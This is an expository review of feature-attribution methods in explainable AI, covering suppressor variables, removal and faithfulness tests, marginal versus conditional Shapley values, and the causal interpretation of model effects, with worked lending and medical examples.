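Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) see a deeper fault in how researchers define importance. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, they argue that an attribution method should have the statistical association property, which means it assigns nonzero importance only to features associated with the target. An associated feature may still score zero.

In the suppressor example, which comes from their paper, X₂ is independent of Y, so a method with the property must give it zero importance. They also describe a more realistic case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may use a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. An explanation that highlights age could lead a doctor to think that age predicts the disease, or to reject a sound model because the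 doctor knows that age doesn't predict it.

Haufe and colleagues say that the following methods violate the property:

- gradients, integrated gradients and LRP;
- Shapley values (depending on how one defines the output for a subset of features), SHAP and LIME;
- permutation importance and pixel flipping;
- partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output at each value of a feature;
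- counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision.

Much of the evidence comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), which derives formulas for many of these methods. It uses two features with correlated noise, only the first of which also contains the target. The optimal linear classifier subtracts a multiple of the second feature, the suppressor, to cancel some of the noise in the first. The size of the second weight relative to the first is c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the two sources of noise and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and the first source has three times the standard deviation of the second, the suppressor gets 2.4 times as much weight as the first feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would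 not remove it.

For pixel flipping, Wilming and colleagues set a feature's weight to zero and measured the rise in squared error. Removing the suppressor raises the error by α²c²s₁², where α is the weight on the first feature when the two weights are scaled to unit length. Permuting the suppressor raises the error by twice as much. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the error rises by 0.25 for removal and 0.51 for permutation, compared with 1.02 and 1.91 for the informative feature. The suppressor's importance is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated.

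A few methods give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the suppressor example, the output X₁ + X₂ equals Y, which has a covariance of 1 with X₁ and 0 with X₂. The methods that score the suppressor zero all use correlations in the data, whereas most others use only the model.

These formulas come from a linear problem with two features, and Wilming and colleagues leave nonlinear cases to future work. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reported simulations in which many methods failed to reject suppressors, but it acknowledges that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

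### Why removal tests don't expose the problem

Haufe and colleagues point out that a faithfulness test will favor a method that gives X₂ a high score. Removing X₂ lowers the model's performance, so the method appears faithful. They list permutation importance, pixel flipping, ROAR and ROAD among the tests with this limitation. The table of drops supports their point, since X₂ has a clear drop in every row, including retraining. Pattern's scores of 1 and 0 imply that removing X₂ should cause no drop. A removal test would therefore count against Pattern, even though it is the only attribution that correctly describes each feature's association with Y.

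The same ambiguity affects the search for watermarks and other artefacts. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that an attribution method could give a watermark high importance even if the model uses it only to cancel noise. A developer who relies on the attribution alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses the watermark as a shortcut to the answer.

### The reply that the model does depend on X₂

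On one view, an explanation should describe the model, so a score of zero for X₂ is unfaithful because the model uses X₂. If X₁ is 0.5, changing X₂ from 0.5 to −1 changes the output from +1 to −1. If a sensor that measures X₂ failed and reported 0 for every case, accuracy would fall to 84.1%, and an engineer who had relied on an explanation that gave X₂ no importance would not know to check the sensor.

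Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature, because on real data the output always equals Y and so is statistically independent of X₂. That independence holds for the data the model usually receives, but the function still depends on X₂, and it gives the right answer on real data only because of that dependence.

The drop for X₂ is also informative about the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* itself says that a suppressor is independent of the target but becomes dependent on it given the other feature. Conditional resampling and retraining aim to detect this conditional association, so on Ewald and colleagues' account the drops of 22.5 and 15.9 points are correct positive results. It is a mistake to read them as evidence of the unconditional association that the statistical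 association property concerns.

Requiring that property can also make scientists miss real discoveries. Haufe and colleagues mention that scientists hope to use explanations to find, for example, a disease that depends on a complex interaction of genes. If two genes acted like the two coins, a method with the property would have to give each gene a score of zero. It could still give the pair a nonzero score, but only if someone thought to score pairs.

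Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that scoring features one at a time is not enough, but they use an example to show why the usual alternative worries them. A patient's blood glucose reading is 85 plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, and 15% of patients have the disease. If a patient's reading is 130 after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 99%. If the breakfast had 100 grams, the probability is less than 0.1%, because the carbohydrate explains the high reading.

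A good model must therefore use the breakfast field, and ordinary Shapley values give large breakfasts a negative contribution to the predicted risk. That negative contribution correctly describes how to interpret a glucose reading, but it is absurd as a statement about who has diabetes. Martin and Haufe's version of the Shapley value gives breakfast no importance, but computing it requires knowing which variables cause which.

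### Matching the test to the purpose

The two sides agree on every number in the suppressor example but disagree about what "important" should mean, which a stated purpose can settle. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* draws a similar conclusion from two applications to real data, arguing that neither of two kinds of Shapley value is right in general. Haufe and colleagues also allow for several notions of a correct explanation, and give the example of a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so as to remove the rest. This limits their claim, because an explanation with the statistical association property would be wrong for this developer. It would give X₂ zero importance, but removing X₂ would lower accuracy by 15.9 points even after retraining.

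For that developer, retraining without the feature measures the relevant loss directly. A scientist who wants to know whether a biomarker is associated with a disease needs a different test. This test trains a model on that biomarker alone and checks whether it beats guessing. In the suppressor example, a model trained on X₁ alone beats guessing by 34.1 points, and one trained on X₂ alone does no better than guessing. In the duplicate example, a model trained on either feature alone beats guessing by 50 points. Ewald and colleagues show that, for optimal models, any improvement in squared error or log loss on this test implies that the feature is associated with the target, which is the property Haufe and colleagues want. Ewald and colleagues also note that an ordinary statistical test of independence may be simpler.

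Some purposes require a test of association as well as a removal test. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another field, such as a test score that runs higher for one group regardless of ability. Removing sex from the inputs can lower accuracy in either case, so the regulator would also have to check whether sex is associated with performance in the data and with the model's output. If the model is removing an irrelevant effect, both associations could be zero, as they are for X₂, even though the removal test alone would make the model look discriminatory.

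## Whether removal shows that a feature causes the model's output

Removing applicants' sex from a hiring model can change its predictions even if sex has no association with job performance. When it does, it is natural to call the sex field a cause of the predictions. Causal claims are easier to establish for a program than for most other systems, because a researcher can rerun it with one input changed and everything else held fixed. It is harder to decide what to put in the changed field and how far one rerun supports claims about other reruns.

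### Inputs as causes of the output

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) starts from the observation that an algorithm's inputs cause its output. It distinguishes an applicant's true income from the number in the income field. An intervention on the model changes only the number, so the researcher doesn't need to know how income, education and postcode affect one another in the world.

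This bears on how to calculate Shapley values, which require the model's output when only some of the features, a set S, are known. If the researcher sets those features to the values x_S, Pearl's do-operator gives

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest, the dropped features, keep the joint distribution they have in the whole population. This is the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], draws the dropped features only from cases that match x_S. Seeing a high income on a form changes what a reader should expect in the other fields, but typing a high income into the form doesn't change those fields. Janzing and colleagues conclude that researchers should draw dropped features from the marginal distribution.

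Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the expected output when x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Features known | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional sampling, x₂ raises the expected output by 1/2 if it joins first and by 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Under marginal sampling, it adds nothing in either order, so its value is 0. The monthly salary field received the same two values earlier. The value of 1/4 is false as a causal claim because changing x₂ does not change the output at any input.

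The paper that introduced SHAP defined SHAP values using the conditional expectation, then approximated it with the marginal expectation because that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that bringing the approximation closer to the conditional expectation makes SHAP worse.

### The case for conditional sampling

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had proposed that kind of change in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. In their view, the output for a feature set S should represent what someone who knows only those features would expect the model to predict. The conditional expectation is the best such guess under squared error. For example, an underwriter who sees only a monthly salary can work out the annual salary, and therefore predict the score of a model that uses only annual salary.

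They tested their methods on simulated data with three features, including a linear case in which the target was the sum of the features plus noise. When the correlation between features exceeded 0.05, marginal sampling was less accurate than all the conditional methods they tried. Janzing and colleagues, however, found that marginal sampling came closer to the correct attributions. They repeatedly picked four measurements from a dataset of smartphone motion readings and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three.

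Neither experiment can settle the dispute, because each team scored the methods against its own definition of a correct attribution. Aas and colleagues calculated the "true" Shapley values from conditional expectations. Janzing and colleagues defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is what marginal sampling gives for a linear model.

A better objection to marginal sampling is that, like permutation, it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 in the example above. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) considers this a practical problem that better data or models could reduce, but considers conditional sampling unsound in principle.

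He argues that, for two features, the conditional Shapley value averages the results of two causal assumptions. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ gets the full 1/2 in the example and x₂ gets 0. If x₂ causes x₁, the credit is reversed. Averaging gives each feature 1/4, but the two assumptions contradict each other, and both are false if a third factor determines both features. This is a good reason not to read the conditional value as a causal effect. It doesn't show that the value is a wrong answer to Aas and colleagues' question, because the underwriter can infer one salary from the other without believing that either causes the other.

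*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value depends on the application. It tested both on a logistic regression that predicted default on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. When a model's log-odds are linear, though, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average, so this ranking was bound to do well.

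A second model in the same paper predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey data on 25,535 people. It did not use body mass index. When the researchers included body mass index among the features to be explained, it still received a nonzero conditional Shapley value. They suggest that this could help an auditor detect indirect reliance on a sensitive attribute that the developer left out, but acknowledge that checking correlations would also work.

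Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what causes the output, because a feature the model ignores has no effect on the output. Their argument doesn't require averaging over the population, since setting a field to zero, or to its value in one reference application, is also an intervention. It also allows some conditional fill-ins. A removal test that resamples x₁ to fit x₂ changes only x₁, so any change in the output is an effect of x₁. Conditional resampling of the removed feature can miss a cause, as it did with the duplicate features, whereas the conditional Shapley value can treat a feature the model ignores as a cause.

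### What one edit establishes

Suppose a bank's score depends on income in steps: 0.3 below $25,000, 0.5 from $25,000 to $50,000, and 0.8 above that. An applicant earns $40,000 and scores 0.5. Replacing her income with 0 lowers the score by 0.2, replacing it with $45,000 has no effect, and replacing it with $60,000 raises the score by 0.3. Each result is an exact counterfactual about the model. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but the bank can run the same application both ways. (If the model's output is partly random, the bank has to compare many runs of each.)

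Each of the three numbers measures the effect of one replacement value on this application, not "the effect of income" in general. An auditor who tried only $45,000 could be misled by the zero, because an unchanged output shows only that the particular edit made no difference. A change in the output does prove that the model depends on the field.

Removing part of an image also adds something in its place, such as a grey square where a dog's ear was. A single test can't separate the effect of the missing ear from the effect of the square. Repeating the test with other replacements can help, because an effect that occurs with grey, blur and patches from other images is less likely to come from any one of them.

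An average accuracy drop measures the net effect across a population. Suppose shuffling the income column lowers accuracy by five percentage points among 1,000 applicants, so the model makes 50 more mistakes. The shuffle may have changed 50 decisions, all from right to wrong, or it may have changed 550, turning 300 right decisions wrong and 250 wrong ones right. A nonzero drop on a fixed model shows that the column affects some outputs, because accuracy could not change otherwise. It doesn't show which applicants were affected, and it can greatly understate how many. A drop after retraining doesn't even show that the column affects some of a model's outputs, because it compares two models instead of two inputs to the same one.

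An attribution is less directly related to any particular effect. At the bank that accepts either a salary or a guarantor, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, but the output is always 0 or 1, so no edit to an application can change it by 1/2. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an attribution from a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change under a stated intervention. Marginal Shapley values average the effects of interventions, but an applicant can't recover the separate effects from the average.

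### Causes that single removals miss

Removal tests rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, examines where this idea fails, using a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would therefore still break if only one throw were removed, so testing one throw at a time would suggest that neither rock broke it.

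Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that the term covers causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. The applicant's salary and guarantor are an example.

In a related case, preemption, one cause acts first and prevents the other from acting. Suppose a second bank's program approves anyone with a salary and checks for a guarantor only if there is no salary. This program gives the same output as the first bank's for every application, so no removal test on the inputs can distinguish them, and someone would have to look inside the program. Mueller suggests searching for preempted causes by removing a cause already found and testing the others again. In this example, once the salary has been removed, removing the guarantor as well changes the decision.

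The problem also occurs when the output is a probability. Suppose a model's logit is −3 and each of two features adds 6. The probability is then 0.047 with neither feature, 0.953 with one and 0.9999 with both. Removing either feature alone lowers the probability by about 0.047, and removing both lowers it by about 0.952. A researcher who ignores effects smaller than 0.05 would discard both features. Measuring the logit would avoid the error here, because each removal lowers it by 6, but it wouldn't help if the features were redundant before the logit was computed.

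Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them, and counting a feature as a cause if either test shows an effect. This works for the salary and the guarantor, since adding either one to an empty application secures the loan. But the two tests can still miss causes. Suppose a bank requires at least two of three things: a salary, a guarantor and a clean repayment record. If an applicant has all three, removing any one leaves two, so the bank still approves the loan. If any one is added to an empty application, the bank still refuses. All six tests show no effect, although these three fields completely determine the decision. Detecting their effect requires changing at least two fields together.

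Testing every combination of fields quickly becomes impossible as the number of fields grows. Three fields have 7 nonempty subsets, 20 fields have 1,048,575, and the 104 columns of the Adult Income table have about 2 × 10³¹. Testing only pairs in that table is feasible, at 5,356 runs per application, but would miss causes whose effect appears only when three fields are removed together. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, in which the researcher repeatedly removes whichever feature now has the largest effect. Under the two-out-of-three rule, removing any single field has zero effect, whether or not the bank uses that field, so the search has no basis for choosing which field to remove first.

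It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Mueller says researchers had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expects that in most networks, several causes of the same effect add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. He still thinks missing a few causes is a problem, even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Single removals would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

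Redundancy also makes rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of others. For two such features, it finds that either order is about equally likely. It proposes averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. The average should vary less than the individual rankings, but it describes the ensemble, and a refused applicant wants to know about the one model that scored her.

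### The impossibility theorem

An attribution might still be useful if its users could infer the model's behaviour from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods this inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions:

- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline data.
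- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method can explain each function separately.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements. The theorem also requires the baseline data to include values away from the input, and the class of possible models to be moderately rich. In a rich enough class, two models can behave differently near the input while their values elsewhere compensate for the difference. Neural networks are easily rich enough.

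A model that uses only income shows how the theorem works. An applicant earns $40,000, and the baseline consists of two people who earn $20,000 and $60,000.

| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $40,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $45,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| $60,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The average baseline score is 0.4, so by completeness the attribution for income is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under both models. A raise of $5,000 would help the applicant under A but hurt her under B. Since the attribution is the same, no rule for reading it can give the right answer for both models. For example, the rule "a positive value means that a raise helps" is right about A but wrong about B.

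The general result has the same form. For any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near an input, the worst-case rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin without looking at the model. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing a model's local behaviour, identifying spurious features and advising people on how to change a decision.

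The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't show that SHAP is no better than random guessing on the models that banks train, where a dip like model B's may be rare. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. The attribution is then the feature's coefficient times its distance from the baseline average, so the user can recover the coefficient unless that distance is zero. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and it would distinguish a model whose output is rising at $40,000 from one whose output is falling. But it describes only very small changes in income.

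The theorem shows that even if an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, users may not be able to infer what they want to know from it. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which isn't quite right, because SHAP and integrated gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model directly. They argue that this simple approach can outperform many complicated attribution methods. An auditor can test whether a raise of up to $10,000 would help the applicant by trying every raise in steps of $100, which takes 100 runs. If several fields may change at once, the auditor can draw random edits and count how many raise the score. About 18,400 draws are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage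 point with 95% confidence, whatever the model. This takes little computation for a model of loan applications, but not for a large language model. Random draws can also miss an effect that occurs only in a narrow range.

### What would settle a causal claim about a model

The claim "income matters to this model" is so vague that a test can show only that some edit to income changes some output. A testable claim has to name the intervention, the replacement value and the population. An auditor might claim that, for applications the bank refused last year, adding $5,000 to the income field and leaving every other field unchanged raises the score on average.

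The auditor should then report the size of the effect and its uncertainty. Suppose that in a random sample of 400 refused applications, the average rise is 0.030, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√400 = 0.005, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.020 to 0.040. Running the model on every refused application would eliminate this sampling error. The standard deviation also matters to applicants, because it suggests that the edit lowers some of their scores.

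The sample provides no direct evidence about other edits. An auditor who wants to generalise should predict the results of new interventions before running them. If the auditor thinks the effect is proportional to the added income, adding $10,000 should raise the score by about 0.06. If the score rises by only 0.03, the original finding is still correct, but the generalisation has failed. Mueller similarly advises checking causal findings on held-out data that differ in controlled ways from the data used to find them. The bank's held-out data might include applications from another region, or edits that add a guarantor and income together.

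A user can test an attribution in the same way by treating its numbers as predicted effects. At the bank that accepts a salary or a guarantor, values of 1/2 and 1/2 imply that removing both will lower the output by 1, which is correct, and that removing only the salary will lower it by 1/2, which is wrong. The infidelity measure already scores comparisons of this kind, but a held-out test must use edits that played no part in producing the attribution.

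## Whether removal shows that a feature causes the outcome in the world

A bank that edits the income field on an application learns how its model responds, but not whether a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. Testing that would require changing her actual income, which might also change her debts, savings and several other fields on the form.

### Editing an input and changing what it measures

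The two kinds of change can have opposite results in the suppressor example, where X₁ = Y − X₂ and the model outputs the sign of X₁ + X₂. In one such case, Y is +1 and both features are 0.5.

| What someone changes | X₁ | X₂ | Model's output | Target Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| The input X₂ alone, to −2 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| X₂ in the world, to −2 | 3 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
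| X₁ in the world, to −3 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Editing the input X₂ reverses the prediction, but changing X₂ in the world also changes X₁, so the sum stays at 1 and the prediction doesn't change. Haufe and colleagues point out that no intervention on either feature affects Y, because Y helps to determine X₁ and neither feature determines Y. X₁ is easier to mistake for a cause because it is associated with Y and the model's accuracy depends on it, but forcing X₁ to a new value in the world changes only the model's prediction, not Y.

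### When a model effect identifies a direct cause

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when a change in the model's output does reveal a cause of the target. Their features take the values 0 and 1. For each case in a dataset, they set feature Xᵢ to 1 and then to 0, leave the other features alone, and subtract the two predicted probabilities. The mean of these differences is the average model intervention effect, or AMIE:

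AMIE(Xᵢ) = E[f(Xᵢ = 1, other features) − f(Xᵢ = 0, other features)]

This closely resembles a fixed-model removal test with a replacement value of 0, but it records the predicted probability instead of accuracy. Their Theorem 1 states that the AMIE is nonzero exactly when Xᵢ is a direct cause of Y, under these assumptions:

- The data come from a causal graph without cycles and are faithful to it, meaning that variables are independent, or conditionally independent, exactly where the graph implies it.
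- The model's output matches the true probability of Y given the features.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- No feature is an effect of Y, even an indirect one.

Given all the direct causes of Y, other features that aren't effects of Y add no information about it. Changing such a feature therefore doesn't change the true probability of Y or an accurate model's output. A feature that does add information must be directly linked to Y, and it must be a cause because none of the features are effects of Y.

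A feature with an AMIE of zero can still affect the outcome. If education affects repayment only by raising income, education has an AMIE of zero, even though a degree would help the borrower repay. The theorem covers only direct causes, and even a direct cause can score zero. Suppose half of all patients have form A of a disease and half have form B. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.6 in form A and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 in form B. The AMIE is zero, the average of 0.4 and −0.4, although the drug affects everyone. If doctors give the drug to 80% of form A patients and 20% of form B patients, the data are faithful to the graph, so the first assumption doesn't exclude this case. Cheng and colleagues prove that a direct cause changes the probability for some combination of features, but then they assume that the average change is nonzero. Exact cancellation should be rare,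 but partial cancellation could easily make an important cause look unimportant.

### What unobserved causes do

Most datasets omit some causes of the target. Cheng and colleagues classify a missing direct cause by whether the dataset includes a feature that causes it, called an activator, or a feature that it causes, called a proxy. A missing cause with neither stands alone. They show that direct causes, activators and proxies all have nonzero AMIEs if no missing direct cause stands alone and their other assumptions hold.

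They treat proxies as suitable substitutes for the missing causes. That may be enough for judging whether a model has learned something sensible, but it isn't enough for anyone who wants to change the outcome. Their introductory example is a model that predicts more drownings when ice cream sales are high. If hot weather causes both but is missing from the dataset, ice cream sales are a proxy for it, and banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

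They also find false links, where a feature has a nonzero AMIE but isn't a direct cause, an activator or a proxy. Suppose an unmeasured disorder raises both blood glucose and the risk of heart disease, and a large breakfast raises glucose but not that risk. Glucose is a proxy for the disorder. A good model corrects the glucose reading for breakfast, as in the diabetes example, so breakfast has a nonzero AMIE. The same can happen if breakfast merely shares an unobserved cause with glucose. In both cases breakfast is independent of heart disease, so a test of independence between the two reveals the false link.

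That test fails when the proxy is a cause of the target. Suppose debt affects repayment, unmeasured thrift affects both debt and the number of savings accounts people open, and unmeasured help from relatives affects both debt and repayment. The number of accounts then has a nonzero AMIE and is associated with repayment, but opening another account would not affect repayment. Cheng and colleagues counted such paths in random graphs with four hidden variables and found between 2 and 10 per 100 graphs, but random graphs are weak evidence about how often this happens in banking or medicine.

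They reject any causal reading when a cause is missing, even if that cause is unrelated to every feature. That seems too strict, because such a cause acts as noise. Drug trials estimate effects despite many unmeasured causes of recovery, since random assignment keeps those causes unrelated to the treatment. In simulations with two to six such causes missing, the reported agreement between true causes and nonzero AMIEs averaged 69% to 86%, compared with nearly 100% when nothing was missing. Extra noise could explain that drop by making real effects harder to detect. For someone planning an intervention, the greater danger is a feature that appears to be a cause but is only a proxy for a missing one.

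### How well the assumptions fit real predictors

The semi-synthetic experiments draw data from published networks with specified causal links. In a car insurance network, the direct causes of a claim's cost are damage to the car, the car's value and theft. Cheng and colleagues made a separate column for each possible value of each variable, which gave 80 features. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, both 98.6% accurate.

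For the logistic regression, the six columns with the largest AMIEs all belonged to direct causes, and the next four did not. Ranking by the regression's coefficients put four columns from direct causes in the top ten, as did ranking by Shapley effects, a global measure based on the Shapley value. On a water treatment network, where the regression was 82.3% accurate, AMIE did no better than Shapley effects, and each put three columns from direct causes in the top ten.

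The theorem separates zero from nonzero, but fitted models rarely produce exact zeros. In the insurance regression, "no accident" had an AMIE of 0.0633, almost the same as the 0.0650 for "moderate damage", although only damage is a direct cause. "Severe accident" scored 0.0152 in the regression and 0.1728 in the random forest. Those two figures would be equal if both models matched the true probabilities, so high accuracy doesn't establish the second assumption. Splitting variables into columns also allows impossible inputs. Setting "severe damage" to 1 in a row where "no damage" is also 1 describes a car that can't exist, so no data can supply the true probability for it.

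Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts who already know the direct causes could use AMIEs to choose between equally accurate models. This use is reasonable, but it requires causal knowledge rather than producing it.

A lender can meet the fourth assumption, because applicants fill in the form before they repay or default. It can hardly meet the third, because health, family support and job security all affect repayment and are related to fields on the form. Diagnostic models usually fail the fourth, because symptoms and test results are effects of the disease. The assumptions fit best when the target is a label that someone assigned by looking at the features, as in image classification. Removal can then plausibly support a causal claim about the labelling, but not about the thing pictured, such as what makes a tumour grow.

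### Partial dependence and the back-door condition

An analyst who knows something about the causal structure can estimate the size of an effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observe that a partial dependence plot, which averages the model's output at each value of a feature, has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, which estimates a causal effect from observational data:

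- partial dependence: E[f(x₁, X_rest)]
- back-door adjustment: E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = E[ E[Y | X₁ = x₁, X_rest] ], where the outer average is over X_rest

The formulas give the same number if f is the true conditional average of Y. That number is a causal effect if the remaining features satisfy the back-door criterion by including no effects of X₁ and blocking every non-causal route between X₁ and Y. According to *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Zhao and Hastie therefore ask for a good predictive model, domain knowledge that supports the causal structure, and a visualisation such as the plot.

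Suppose half of a bank's borrowers took a budgeting course. High earners make up 80% of those who took it and 20% of those who didn't, so half of all borrowers are high earners. The model correctly gives these probabilities of repayment:

| | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| High income | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Partial dependence is 0.65 without the course and 0.75 with it, a difference of 0.10, which is also the AMIE of the course. If income influences who takes the course and nothing unmeasured affects both the course and repayment, then 0.10 is the effect of the course. If instead the course raises income, comparing those who took it with those who didn't gives the full effect, 0.84 − 0.56 = 0.28, and partial dependence misses most of it by holding income fixed. If diligent people are more likely both to take the course and to repay, the true effect could be zero.

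All three accounts fit the same records and the same model, so no removal test could distinguish them. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) makes a related distinction between direct and total effects on the model's output. It proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which hold the other features at their original values, and it uses a causal model to plot total effects.

### Causal Shapley values

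Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build causal relations between features into the attribution. Unlike Janzing and colleagues, they don't separate real features from input fields. The output for a set of known features S is again E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but here the intervention takes place in the world and can change the features outside S.

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, adding 20 rentals for each degree. On a winter day 3 degrees below the yearly average, it predicts 60 fewer rentals than average. Winter days are typically 5 degrees below the yearly average. Marginal sampling attributes −60 to temperature and 0 to season. If season causes temperature, setting the season first lowers the expected output by 100, and the unusually mild temperature then raises it by 40. Setting temperature first lowers the output by 60, after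 which season adds nothing. The causal Shapley values average the two orders, giving −50 for season and −10 for temperature.

An autumn day with the same temperature gets the same prediction but a different explanation. If autumn days are typically 2 degrees above the yearly average, season gets +20 and temperature gets −80. A related method, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only orders in which causes precede their effects. For the winter day, it would give season −100 and temperature +40.

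Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce identical feature data. Under causal Shapley values, the first feature gets credit for its indirect effect when it causes the second, but not when the second causes it or an outside factor causes both. Conditional Shapley values are the same for all four structures, so they can't reflect this difference.

Causal Shapley values still explain the prediction, because the target doesn't appear in their definition. In the suppressor example, with both features at 0.5 and the sum X₁ + X₂ as the score, X₁ gets 0.75 and X₂ gets 0.25, although neither feature affects Y. X₂ gets credit because the calculation also sets X₂ after fixing X₁, and once X₁ is fixed, it can no longer cancel the change in X₂.

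Martin and Haufe include the target, Y, in their formula, E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]. They intervene on the other features but only observe Xⱼ, so a blood glucose reading still gets credit for predicting diabetes, even though the reading doesn't cause the disease. Their method also assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes (hidden confounders).

### Advice that changes the score but not the outcome

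The distinction matters in practice for algorithmic recourse, which tells people how to reverse an unfavourable decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real condition. In its example, a hospital uses a model to admit visitors with a low risk of Covid. Cough drops may get a visitor admitted by hiding her symptoms, but she is just as infectious, whereas vaccination could lower her risk of Covid.

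Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a similar problem in lending, where applicants might open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. Suppose 100 people with three cards repay 80% of the time and 100 people with one card repay 60% of the time. The bank lends when the predicted probability of repayment is at least 75%, and advises those with one card to get two more. If they all get them and their finances don't change, the bank has 200 people with three cards, who repay 70% of the time. A retrained model then rejects everyone, including the 100 whom the old model correctly accepted.

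König and colleagues would restrict advice to causes of the target and recommend the easiest action that is likely enough to bring improvement. Predicting the result for one person requires the full set of equations by which the variables determine one another. If only the causal graph is known and there are no hidden confounders, the method can predict the average result for similar people. Avasarala and colleagues instead look for a model that stays the same when the bank retrains it on people who have followed its advice. They report that accounting for causal responses reduced the incentive to manipulate non-causal features in semi-synthetic and real credit data.

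A refused applicant may still have reason to want an explanation that is faithful to the model. König and colleagues distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, which requires knowing what the model actually based the decision on. An applicant who learns that the bank penalised her for having only one card can argue that the rule is unfair, even though opening two more wouldn't make her a safer borrower.

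### Attributions compared with known causal effects

Recent studies check attributions against causal effects in simulations. *Causal SHAP* (2025) first estimates a causal graph from the data, then weights SHAP's attributions by the strength of the causal paths to the target. It tests the weighted attributions on synthetic data with a known causal structure. On real data such as the budgeting records, the estimated graph would be the weak point, because several graphs fit the records equally well.

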